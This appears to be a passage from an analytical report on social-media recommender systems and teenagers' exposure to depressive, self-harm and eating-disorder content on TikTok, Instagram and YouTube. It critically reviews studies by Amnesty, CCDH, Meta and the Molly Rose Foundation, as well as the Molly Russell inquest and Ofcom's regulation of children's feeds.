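Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of the recommendations in the automated test, whereas up to half of the videos in the manual feeds were sad or depressive within 20 minutes. The difference is partly because some videos from the original account had disappeared from TikTok before the researchers could copy them, which left fewer in the history. Amnesty also says that a real user's phone may send TikTok more information than its automated set-up did.

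Amnesty acknowledges that 12 accounts is a small sample and that its researcher didn't behave entirely like a real user. This probably makes the tests understate some effects and overstate others. Real teenagers like, save and share videos, which would give TikTok stronger signals. But few of them watch every sad video twice and skip everything else, and the 2023 accounts with mixed interests suggest that other interests can keep such videos rare. Sapieżyński also warned that the French result might not hold in English, because TikTok may spend more on moderating English videos.

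### Later tests

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of the platform, which took about nine person-months. The results had changed significantly in three years. Watching a video was now the strongest signal, and watching it for longer or more than once increased the effect. Amnesty's accounts were therefore using a very powerful signal, and the percentages Amnesty reported may go out of date quickly.

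A separate team obtained similar figures in January 2026. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new accounts from American internet addresses for a week and used a language model to identify videos about mental health. These videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them for an extra 25 seconds, which is within the range Amnesty found in its American accounts in 2023. The share was 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for accounts that watched every video for about the same time.

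Even the accounts that skipped the videos first watched each one for about seven seconds, longer than many people take to swipe. All 30 accounts also began by searching for phrases about depression or mental health. The tests included no account that had never searched, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 11–13% was due to the searches and how much TikTok would have shown anyway.

Half of the accounts had searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as a question about why they felt so lonely, and half had asked for help or advice. The type of search made little difference to how much mental-health material the accounts received. Among accounts that kept watching it, those that had asked for help received more supportive videos, but Jamie and colleagues still found potentially harmful ones among them, including some on suicide and self-harm. The model's labels for harmful and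 supportive videos were only moderately accurate, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact shares.

These results can be explained without TikTok treating sadness differently from other topics. Kaplan and colleagues tested cooking, fitness and sports betting, and TikTok's feed also responded to what accounts watched on those topics. Marking videos "Not Interested" usually reduced a theme more than skipping them did. But when accounts that had rejected a theme started watching it again, it came to dominate many of their feeds again. This effect was weaker for betting than for cooking and fitness. If it also applies to sad videos, a teenager who had cleared them from the feed could bring them back by watching them during one bad week.

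### What young users described

Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty in 2023 that he watched sad videos when he was low, and that TikTok kept recommending them after his mood had improved.

For the French study, Amnesty interviewed three young people who had experienced depression or self-harm, along with several parents. Two families had lost 15-year-old daughters to suicide, Marie in 2021 and Charlize in 2023. Maëlle, 18, said she joined TikTok for funny videos while bullying at school was affecting her mental health. A sad song caught her attention, she watched more videos that used it, and within weeks, she estimated, up to three-quarters of her feed was about mental-health struggles. She felt less alone, but she also said the videos "kept my head underwater".

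Maëlle's account fits the test results well, including the role of music. It can't establish how much TikTok contributed to her illness, because she had already begun to harm herself. Amnesty found its interviewees through Algos Victima, a collective that supports families taking legal action over social media harms, so they were likely to be among the worst affected. One of them, Édouard, mostly watched TikTok videos reposted on Instagram, where TikTok's recommender does not choose what users see.

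Amnesty also compares its percentages with figures from the Instagram feed of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died after an act of self-harm, but acknowledges that the categories may not match.

### TikTok's replies

In a July 2023 letter to Amnesty, TikTok said that it interrupted repetitive patterns of videos that might be fine if seen occasionally. In an October letter responding to the findings, it said that its systems for doing this already covered misery, hopelessness and sadness, and that it was adding more mental-health topics. It disputed Amnesty's description of its data collection but did not challenge the test results.

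Amnesty International had argued that TikTok's feed clearly picks up on users' emotions. In further replies from April and May 2025, included in Amnesty's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025), TikTok rejected the idea that it "is somehow aware of and utilizes a user's emotional state" to recommend videos.

The tests show that TikTok recommends more sad videos to an account that watches sad videos. They do not support Amnesty's claim that TikTok detects users' emotions, because the automated accounts had none. TikTok's denial that it detects emotions does not rebut the test results, since a system that recommends videos based on watch time can exploit a low mood without detecting it.

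TikTok did not comment on the French findings before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Northeastern University that the experiment had "no regard for how real people use TikTok" and was "designed to reach a predetermined result". The spokesperson said 95% of the videos shown to the automated accounts were unrelated to self-harm, and that TikTok removes nine in ten videos that break its rules before anyone views them.

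The criticism about realism is partly fair, for the reasons Amnesty itself gives. The 95% figure excludes sad and depressive videos, for which the French test produced its clearest result. The remaining 5% would still mean ten self-harm videos in every 200 for a child of 13. A video that TikTok removes before anyone sees it can't appear in a feed, so the removal figure is irrelevant to what the researchers recorded.

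French prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 November 2025 into whether TikTok had promoted suicide and failed to report related content. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*, members of parliament who had called for a criminal inquiry cited Amnesty's work among other evidence. Amnesty announced that it would also file a complaint under the DSA. TikTok denies the allegations.

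## Eating-disorder and body-image content on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube

Amnesty International used accounts with no real users behind them, so its tests could show what TikTok recommended but not what it had shown to people who were already ill. For eating disorders, researchers have also collected patients' own feeds, and Meta has studied what Instagram showed to teenagers who felt bad about their bodies. This evidence helps answer whether a recommender system pushes harmful material at vulnerable people or responds to people who look for it, which the earlier cases left open.

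Looking for eating-disorder content can be a symptom of an eating disorder. Beat, a British eating-disorder charity, quotes someone with anorexia who says part of them wants to see content that will lead them to harm themselves further.

### Eight accounts on TikTok

For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group based in the United States, tested TikTok with eight new accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old. In each of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, it set up a "standard" account with a randomly generated female name and a "vulnerable" account with "loseweight" in its username. CCDH chose that kind of username because earlier research had found that people in Instagram's pro-eating-disorder groups often put such words in theirs.

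Researchers scrolled through each "For You" feed for 30 minutes. They watched every video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked it, and skipped everything else immediately.

| Main subject of the video | Four standard accounts | Four "loseweight" accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

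CCDH classed the videos in the last two rows as harmful. The "loseweight" accounts received three times as many of these videos (109 against 35) and 12 times as many about self-harm and suicide. CCDH concluded that TikTok "identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it".

The table doesn't support this very well. If TikTok had treated "loseweight" as a sign of worry about weight, it would presumably have recommended more videos about diets. But the "loseweight" accounts received a fifth as many body-image videos as the others, and only six more about eating disorders. Nearly all the extra harmful videos were about self-harm and suicide, neither of which appeared in the usernames.

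Chance could explain the difference. The researchers liked every relevant video, so an account that happened to receive a few sad ones early would then have received more. In the "loseweight" accounts, mental-health videos rose from 6% of the feed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. CCDH published only totals for each group of four accounts, so one or two accounts may have received most of the 74 self-harm videos. Amnesty later found that accounts run with identical instructions could get quite different feeds.

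Whatever effect the usernames had, four hours of scrolling TikTok on accounts registered to 13-year-olds brought up 144 recommended videos about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide. One standard account received a video about suicide after 2 minutes and 38 seconds.

CCDH's most quoted figure, that TikTok showed teenagers a body-image or mental-health video every 39 seconds, is less useful. It includes videos about beauty products and healthy weight loss, and it depends on how fast the researchers swiped, since someone who skips videos on other topics immediately sees far more videos per minute.

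TikTok objected that the sample was small and that the accounts did not behave like real users, according to Good Morning America. The small sample does weaken the comparison of usernames. It matters less to the question of whether TikTok would recommend such videos to a 13-year-old at all, because one account is enough to show that.

### What counted as harmful

CCDH's labels are also open to dispute. In the TikTok test, it counted educational and recovery videos about eating disorders as harmful. CCDH's reasons were that researchers often could not tell a video's intent and that well-meant videos can still distress people.

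Later research partly supports this decision. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags. Half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or romanticised descriptions of starvation. But 58% contained supportive material, so some posts contained both. Counting recovery posts as all harmful or all helpful would therefore either exaggerate the problem or hide much of it.

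Platforms have difficulty separating harmful eating-disorder content from helpful content. When YouTube widened its rules in 2023, it acknowledged in *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content* that the same recovery story might comfort some viewers and trigger others. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts shared for Eating Disorders Awareness Week. One was a personal account of an eating disorder, and the other advised people on how to talk about those who look underweight.

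Hashtags are also hard to classify. CCDH reported that eating-disorder content on TikTok had 13.2 billion views, based on 56 hashtags. Pro-eating-disorder videos were concentrated in 35 of these, which had 59.9 million views, less than 0.5% of the total. The other 21 mixed such videos with healthy discussion. Banning a hashtag may also have little effect. TikTok banned #SkinnyTok in June 2025, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that similar videos remained available.

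### One step on YouTube

For CCDH's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), researchers searched YouTube for 20 terms related to eating disorders and chose 100 of the top results that they judged harmful. They opened each video from an account registered to a 13-year-old American girl and recorded the first ten videos in the "Up Next" panel. They cleared the account's history and cookies each time, so YouTube had little to base its recommendations on except her age, her sex and the video on the screen.

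CCDH judged that 344 of the 1,000 recommendations broke YouTube's rules on eating-disorder content. Another 294 concerned eating disorders or weight loss without breaking the rules, and 50 of the 1,000 involved self-harm or suicide. At least two researchers agreed on each label. CCDH put less extreme videos about eating disorders in a separate category this time, so the count of 344 avoids the main problem with the TikTok labels.

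The test shows that YouTube often followed one harmful video with more of the same. A system that recommends related videos will do this for any topic, including anorexia, unless a safeguard prevents it. The result therefore suggests mainly that YouTube's safeguards often failed. The researchers examined recommendations only one step from a video that was already harmful, so the test doesn't establish the "rabbit hole" that CCDH described.

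CBS News blurred this point in *YouTube algorithms consistently push eating disorder and self-harm content*, which described the starting videos as being about weight loss, diet or exercise. If that were right, the finding would also apply to a girl who watched an ordinary workout video, which would be much more alarming. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, also exaggerated when he wrote that the algorithm had a "deep, sick sense of a teen's vulnerable psychologies", because the account had no history from which YouTube could have learned about the user's psychology.

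YouTube told CBS News that it "continually works with mental health experts" on its recommendations for teenagers, but declined to say why its algorithms recommended eating-disorder videos to them. It had previously said that it began limiting repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body weights to American teenagers in 2023. CCDH's method was a poor test of that limit because it wiped the viewing history, so YouTube had no record of what the girl had already seen. YouTube could still have limited the number of such videos in a single panel.

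CCDH also reported 100 of the recommended videos to YouTube as harmful. Two weeks later YouTube had removed 17, restricted one to adults and added a panel with crisis resources to another. The other 81 were unchanged, either because enforcement was poor or because YouTube's moderators read the rules more narrowly than CCDH did.

CCDH (2025) repeated the test for teenagers in the EU, and CCDH published another round in July 2026. Citi Newsroom describes the British version, in which researchers viewed ten potentially harmful videos from the account of a 13-year-old girl and classified the next 100 recommendations. One in ten was harmful, compared with one in four in 2024. With samples of 100, this fall of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points. The uncertainty is larger than that because the recommendations came from only ten starting videos, but American and EU accounts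 produced similar results.

CCDH's Alexandra Johnson said the improvement showed that regulation has an effect. British and EU rules do not apply to American teenagers, but their recommendations seem to have improved as well. YouTube may have changed its system everywhere because of those rules, or for some other reason. Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) points out that the company was already taking steps against eating-disorder videos when CCDH ran its first test.

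### The feeds of people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and to 49 healthy controls. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the main results.

| Type of video | Extra delivered to people with eating disorders | The same figure as a multiple |
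|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | About 2.5 times |
| Dieting | +335% | About 4.4 times |
| Exercise | +142% | About 2.4 times |
| "Toxic" eating-disorder videos, similar to pro-anorexia content | +4,343% | About 44 times |

Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) gives the last figure as "over 4,000 times more", which is about 100 times too high. Even the correct multiple doesn't show how common the videos were. For example, if one in every 10,000 videos shown to healthy users were toxic (an invented figure), 44 times as many would still be less than 0.5% of the feed.

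*Blurring the Boundaries* gives absolute figures for 42 people with eating disorders, who may be the same patients. TikTok delivered an average of 5,871 videos to each of them in a month, including 39 that the researchers classed as pro-eating-disorder, or just over one a day. Such videos made up 1.2% of each feed on average. The median was 0.3%, so a few people with very high shares, up to 20%, had pulled up the average.

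The healthy group's rate can't be calculated from these percentages, because the 2026 paper identified videos with a newer method that also catches misspelled hashtags. The new count is probably still too low, because the method misses videos without a relevant hashtag and the researchers excluded videos with both recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags, about a quarter of those they had identified.

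So the typical patient's feed was not full of pro-anorexia videos, though one video a day that praises starvation still matters for someone trying to recover. The 4.4-fold difference for dieting videos may matter more from day to day, since they are presumably much more common.

The evidence on symptoms is mixed. The 2024 study found that people whose feeds leaned more towards the four types of video had more severe symptoms. The 2026 paper found no significant link between symptoms and the amount of recovery or pro-eating-disorder content. However, it compared patients only with one another, and with 42 people it had a 50% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3.

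### Meta's study of Instagram

Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) described an internal Meta document that outsiders could not have produced. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, according to Deccan Chronicle's reprint of the report. Meta's researchers then sampled the posts these teenagers saw over three months.

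For the 223 who often felt bad, "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to tech360.tv's *Internal Meta Research Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content*.

The category includes posts about disordered eating, posts that pass judgement on body types, and posts with "prominent display" of the chest, buttocks or thighs, which presumably covers some photos of people in swimwear. The 10.5% is therefore not comparable with the 1.2% for pro-eating-disorder videos on TikTok. Instagram does not ban posts in this category, although Meta's researchers noted that parents, teenagers and outside experts had told the company they could be harmful.

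A Chinese-language summary of the Reuters report, by the journalist 段 (Duan), adds that the teenagers who felt worst also saw more posts that Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, or harm and suffering. These posts made up 27% of what they saw, nearly twice the share for other teenagers.

Meta's researchers stressed that they had not proved that Instagram made anyone feel worse, and said that some teenagers might be looking for the material, according to The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer. He added that Meta was working to match what teenagers see to PG-13, the American film rating that cautions parents of children under 13.

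Stone did not dispute the figures in the reply. It is also unclear how much a film rating would help, because a PG-13 rating does not limit how many thin people a film shows or how many remarks it includes about their bodies.

This is better evidence than the outside tests in some ways. The sample was much larger, the researchers used records of what people saw instead of their memories, and Meta had no obvious interest in finding a gap. But the percentages cover everything the teenagers saw on Instagram, which would include posts from accounts they followed. A teenager who followed 50 fitness models could have had a high percentage even if the recommender system had no effect.

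### Does the system push or follow?

In tests with invented accounts, researchers decide what each account does, so the results cannot reflect a real user's wish to see the material. These tests can show that TikTok or YouTube responds to interest in eating disorders, but not how many teenagers show that interest. Patients' feeds and Meta's study show which real users received more of the material, but those users' illness or unhappiness could have influenced what they watched, searched for and followed.

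*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), a research review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, reports that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than healthy users to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to be shown them. Both groups used TikTok about equally, so heavier use cannot explain the gap. This suggests that TikTok does not simply show users what they ask for.

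The review suggests that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time, which would still be a response to the user. People can watch a video to the end, or search for more, without pressing "like", and someone ashamed of an eating disorder has good reason not to press it. Michigan State University's page therefore makes a second error in saying that people receive the videos whether or not they engage with them "in any way", because the study compared likes, which are only one form of engagement.

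A small difference in behaviour could also produce a large difference in exposure. In the toy feed at the start, a user who finished one kind of video twice as often as other kinds doubled the odds of seeing it with each round. After five or six rounds, those odds would be 32 to 64 times as high, a range that includes the 44-fold gap. Real feeds have checks that the toy lacks, and a patient's nightly searches for such videos could also produce a gap that large. But a system that only follows a slight preference can still cause most of the resulting exposure.

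Anna Mockel, who developed anorexia at 14, told CBS News that much of the eating-disorder content she saw came up in her YouTube feed, and that she "gravitated towards that because it's what was already going on for me". In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (2025), Parnell and colleagues interviewed 17 young people and identified similar themes, including "View One, See More" and "Morbid Curiosity". People may watch a video out of morbid curiosity without wanting to see more like it.

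Recovery content is the clearest case in which a feed may work against what a user wants. Among the 42 patients in the 2026 paper, those who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos. The correlation was 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos each person received. TikTok may treat the two kinds as one interest, in which case someone looking for help would also be sent encouragement to starve. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, and some patients may have sought out both. Removing everything about eating disorders would also remove the kind of support that the 31 British adults in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* had found in the same feeds.

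Studies that follow people over time could show which comes first, but those done so far are weak. The 2026 review describes a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive TikTok content, as would be expected if people with disordered eating seek it out, and then the disordered eating and the engagement increased together. The analysis did not separate changes within each person from differences between people. A nine-month study of 229 Belgian girls did, and found no significant effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image, but it was too small to rule one out.

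There is better evidence that the videos can affect people who did not choose them. In an experiment described in Hogg (2024), researchers randomly divided 273 women aged 18 to 28 into two groups and showed one group seven to eight minutes of TikTok videos about dieting, weight loss and exercise. That group's satisfaction with their bodies fell immediately. Because the women were assigned at random, the fall cannot be explained by less satisfied women choosing to watch such videos. However, the researchers selected the videos themselves, excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, and measured only the immediate effect on body image, not whether anyone became ill.

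NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* describes a later, longer study by the University of Melbourne, running from August 2025 to August 2026. It follows participants for six months and compares the appearance videos they see on TikTok with their body dissatisfaction and symptoms. Repeated measurements could show whether a feed changes before or after a person's symptoms worsen. To find out how much of the change TikTok caused, researchers would also need to switch personalisation off for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

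## The death of Molly Russell and British regulation of children's feeds

Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl, was 14 when she died in November 2017. The inquest into her death ended on 30 September 2022. A coroner has to explain one death from whatever records he can get. He can't test the effect of personalisation by switching it off for half of a group of teenagers and comparing them with the rest.

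### What the inquest established

In her last six months, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, and 2,100 of them related to depression, self-harm or suicide, according to Malay Mail (2023). That is about 13%, or nearly 12 a day. The count excludes posts she viewed without saving, sharing or liking them, and it does not show how each post reached her.

In his *Regulation 28 report to prevent future deaths*, the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of posts and videos, some of which the platforms had supplied without Molly asking. He thought these periods had probably harmed her. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. Walker did not estimate how much of the material the recommender systems had supplied, and he did not rule out that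 Molly had looked for some of it herself.

Walker concluded that Molly had died by harming herself, at a time when she was depressed and what she had seen online was also affecting her badly. He found that the content had probably "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way", which is the ordinary, low legal threshold for a contributing cause at an inquest. He did not find that the posts were the main cause, or that Molly would have lived without them. He also described her as already depressed when the material affected her. The inquest therefore faced the same difficulty as the eating-disorder studies in separating the effects of illness from those of viewing, which Walker resolved by judging the evidence in her case.

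After hearing the companies' witnesses, the coroner found that their products had contributed to Molly's death. Campaigners often describe this as the first time anyone held social media companies responsible for a child's death. That overstates the finding's legal effect, because an inquest cannot decide civil or criminal liability.

Elizabeth Lagone of Meta told the inquest she believed the posts that the family regarded as encouraging suicide were safe when Molly viewed them, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*. But Judson Hoffman of Pinterest, where users collect and share images, accepted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Her family later praised Pinterest for engaging sincerely with the inquest, in a statement that their lawyers, Leigh Day, published in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online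 safety*.

### Why a coroner could see the records

Researchers outside the companies have no general right to see what a platform showed a particular person. Joanna asked Facebook about her own data and received no meaningful answer. Data donation requires the consent of a living user. A coroner, however, can legally require people to produce documents. Relatives take part in an inquest, so their lawyers can press for disclosure and question the companies' staff.

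Even so, obtaining the information took years. Babbs (2022), in *Reflections on the inquest into the death of Molly Russell*, credits the exceptional persistence of the family and the coroner, and says companies had avoided disclosure in some earlier inquests. The Online Safety Act has since allowed Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to demand such information from platforms when a coroner is investigating a child's death.

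Walker sent his report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. His concerns included the lack of age checks at sign-up and of separate services for children, parents' inability to see what a child was viewing, and the use of algorithms to supply content together with adverts. He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new legislation. A coroner can't order a company to change anything, but each recipient had 56 days to say what it would do or why it planned to do nothing. All of them replied, but Molly's father, Ian Russell, was disappointed by the answers and said Meta had shown no "significant change in direction".

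### What the Online Safety Act requires of a feed

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and its duties to protect children from harmful content took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's codes of practice set out how recommender systems should handle three groups of content.

| Content | In children's feeds |
|---|---|
| Pornography, and content that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Exclude it |
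| Bullying, hateful or abusive content, serious violence, dangerous challenges | Exclude it or make it much less prominent |
| Other content that could seriously harm children, including some depressive material | Act on it once identified |

Under the codes, large platforms should also let children give negative feedback on what the system recommends. A company may choose other measures, but it must record how these meet its legal duties.

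Much of the material in the earlier cases falls in the bottom row of the table or outside it. A video in which a teenager cries and says that nothing will improve does not encourage suicide. Amnesty worried about long runs of such videos, like the "binge periods" Walker described. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity founded by Molly's family, objects that platforms must deal with depressive content once they know about it but don't have to use detection software to find it. Under that rule, a platform that searches less for such content has less of it to remove.

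These protections also depend on the platform knowing which users are children. Ofcom asks for "highly effective age assurance", which can mean checking a photo ID or estimating age from a face scan. A date of birth typed at sign-up does not count. TikTok relies partly on age inference, which estimates a user's age from behaviour. If the software mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult, the child gets an adult's feed. *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026) reported that Ofcom's Kate Davies said age inference was "not in our guidance as an effective method of age check".

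### The Molly Rose Foundation's tests

The Molly Rose Foundation has tested Instagram and TikTok twice. For *Preventable yet pervasive* (2023), researchers used accounts in the name of a 15-year-old girl and analysed popular posts under hashtags linked to suicide and self-harm. They also classified 100 Reels that Instagram played automatically and judged 99 of them harmful. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, responded to some of the examples by saying that "people of good faith strongly disagree" about where to draw the line.

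For the second study, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers again posed as a 15-year-old British girl. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they examined posts under similar hashtags, which also gave the recommender systems data on the user's apparent interests. In May and June 2025 they watched 300 recommended Reels and 342 videos on TikTok's "For You" feed, one after another. They classed 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos as harmful.

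These percentages show how far a feed can narrow for a user with an intense interest in the subject. The foundation says it did not try to imitate an ordinary 15-year-old, and the study had no control account that ignored such posts, so it can't show what an ordinary 15-year-old would have received. Seven in eight of the posts Molly herself engaged with were on other subjects. In Amnesty's tests, too, accounts that mixed sad videos with other interests saw few sad ones. Posts offering peer support or advice on wellbeing appeared regularly under the hashtags, but TikTok recommended only one to the foundation.

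"Harmful" was also a broad label, covering both posts that promoted suicide or self-harm and posts expressing intense hopelessness, which the researchers thought risky in large amounts. Most of the Reels qualified only on the second ground. On TikTok, 8% of the harmful videos promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, or about 26 of the 342. Those videos most clearly fit the Act's strictest category. Recommending 26 such videos to a 15-year-old is a serious failure, but removing them all would still leave the headline figure near 90%.

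The two studies' results for Reels can be compared over time. The last column shows how much of each change could be due to chance if every video were an independent draw.

| Content of recommended Reels | 2023 | 2025 | Change, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes or glorifies suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% | −5 points (±7) |
| Refers to suicide methods | 14% | 20% | +6 points (±8) |
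| Refers to suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 55% | 44% | −11 points (±11) |
| Intense depression or despair | 99% | 97% | −2 points (±3) |

In September 2024, between the two tests, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings for young users. The foundation credits them with changing the type of harmful post recommended, but samples of 100 Reels from one year and 300 from another are not enough to support that claim. None of the changes is clearly larger than chance could produce, although the fall in posts about suicidal thoughts comes close. The real uncertainty is greater than this comparison suggests, as it was in Amnesty's French test. The safer conclusion is that Teen Accounts did not stop Instagram from filling this feed with despairing posts.

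The claim that TikTok got worse is based on a comparison of posts under hashtags, because the foundation had not measured TikTok's "For You" feed in 2023. The share of popular posts under the chosen hashtags that researchers classed as harmful rose from 49% to 66%. Sampling error alone can't explain that rise, but the figures describe what a user could find under a hashtag, not what TikTok recommended. On Instagram the equivalent share hardly changed (48% to 47%), while posts glorifying suicide or self-harm fell from 13% to 5%. The foundation credited Instagram for that fall and for blocking searches for all the hashtags the foundation had used in 2023.

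The foundation was less impressed by the new feedback buttons. Ofcom wanted children to be able to reject recommendations, but both platforms added a prompt that also let them ask for more. When the researchers responded positively to posts about suicide, they got a message saying that they would see similar content for the next 30 days. The foundation called this "gaming" the rules. Asking people what they want may well be better than guessing from watch time, but it was a mistake to offer that option on posts about suicide. The foundation had warned Ofcom beforehand that companies might subvert the measure. Ofcom replied that platforms needed flexibility in how they adjusted their systems.

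The foundation also complains about Ofcom's estimate that the measures for keeping the most harmful content out of feeds would cost a company about £80,000, plus up to £20,000 a year. The low cost alone doesn't prove that the rules are weak, because a cheap change to a ranking system can have a large effect, as the reply weight on X shows. But it does suggest that Ofcom expected companies to adjust their existing systems rather than find a new way of choosing what children see.

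The researchers counted 67 adverts next to harmful posts, roughly one for every ten videos. Walker had worried about something similar in 2022. On TikTok, many of the adverts were for skincare and make-up. The foundation could not tell whether TikTok had selected them because the account's owner seemed to be in a low mood or only because she was a teenage girl.

TikTok told Euronews that the findings "don't reflect the real experience of people on our platform", and that it proactively removes 99% of content that breaks its rules. *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* (Galvin, 2025) also reported that Meta called the method "limited" and pointed to its Teen Accounts. TikTok's first point is fair for typical users. The removal rate is a weak defence, because a feed can show hundreds of depressing videos that don't break the rules.

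### What changed after July 2025

The foundation finished its feed tests about a month before the children's duties took effect, and surveyed nearly 2,000 young people weeks before that date. Both therefore provide a baseline for the new rules, not a test of them. In the survey, half of the girls had seen harmful content, such as posts about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, within a single week (The Independent, *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online*, 2025).

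Ofcom ran its own survey before and after. In November and December 2025, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 remembered seeing or hearing something harmful online in the previous four weeks, much the same as in March and April, according to Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). When asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through their feed, the most common answer.

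This result is disappointing, but the 73% total is an imprecise measure of changes in suicide and self-harm content. It is dominated by bullying, which 62% of the children recalled, and hateful content, which 51% recalled, so posts about suicide could have become much rarer without changing the total. The second survey also took place only four months after the duties began.

Other evidence is mixed. Among nearly 10,000 teenagers in England and Wales, the share who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026). CCDH's repeat test of YouTube also found fewer harmful recommendations to a British account. But Hedrih (2026), in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, describes a study in which about one in three English secondary pupils had come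 across self-harm content in the past month, most without looking for it. Pupils may not know which of their own pauses and replays caused the content to appear, so the finding only partly shows whether their behaviour prompted it.

Two later tests examined safety features instead of feeds. In autumn 2025 the foundation, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and American researchers reported that only eight of 47 teen-safety tools on Instagram worked fully (Value The Markets, *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*). Meta said the report misrepresented its work. A wider test in June 2026 covered 86 features on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, more than half of which were broken, hard to find or missing (Priyadarshini, 2026, *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*). Neither test measured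 whether the mix of recommended videos had changed. Repeating the foundation's 2025 procedure, with an ordinary account alongside the primed one, would be a fairly easy way to find out.

### Ofcom's enforcement

Ofcom began with the services it considered most dangerous, such as suicide forums, and with pornography sites that lacked age checks. It also collected risk assessments from more than 100 companies and found unacceptable problems in many of the assessments. It turned to the large feeds later, and in March 2026 it sent Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube a list of demands and gave them seven weeks to answer. One demand was that they stop pushing harmful content into children's feeds.

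Meta agreed to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube offered no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom said it was "deeply concerned" and used its legal powers to demand details of how Meta, TikTok and YouTube detect harmful content and keep it from children. It can also commission an expert's report on a company's systems, or require a company to let it observe them remotely. Ofcom could use these powers to examine directly how a recommender system works, which the foundation and Amnesty have had to infer from the outside.

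On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok was protecting children from harmful content, with particular attention to its age checks. Companies that rely on age inference must switch to another method without delay or prove with reliable evidence that their age inference works, according to La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026). TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

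In September Ofcom (2026) also began investigating whether Pornhub's age checks were adequate. In October Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instants, a new Instagram feature, before launching it.

The focus on age leaves a gap, because even a perfect age check does not improve what the system recommends to users it correctly identifies as children. The foundation's chief executive, Andy Burrows, called in October for a separate investigation of TikTok's algorithm after the inquest into the death of another 14-year-old, Adriana Retyte. EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death* (2026) reports that the coroner, Johanna Thompson, said Adriana had viewed suicide-related videos and images on TikTok in the week before she died and that such material could have influenced her. Thompson's wording was more cautious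 than Walker's about Molly.

### The ban on accounts for under-16s

On 15 June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban under-16s from social media, following Australia's model. Its consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, with nine in ten parents in favour, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under-16s*. The ban covers platforms that combine social interaction, users' own posts and algorithms, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp.

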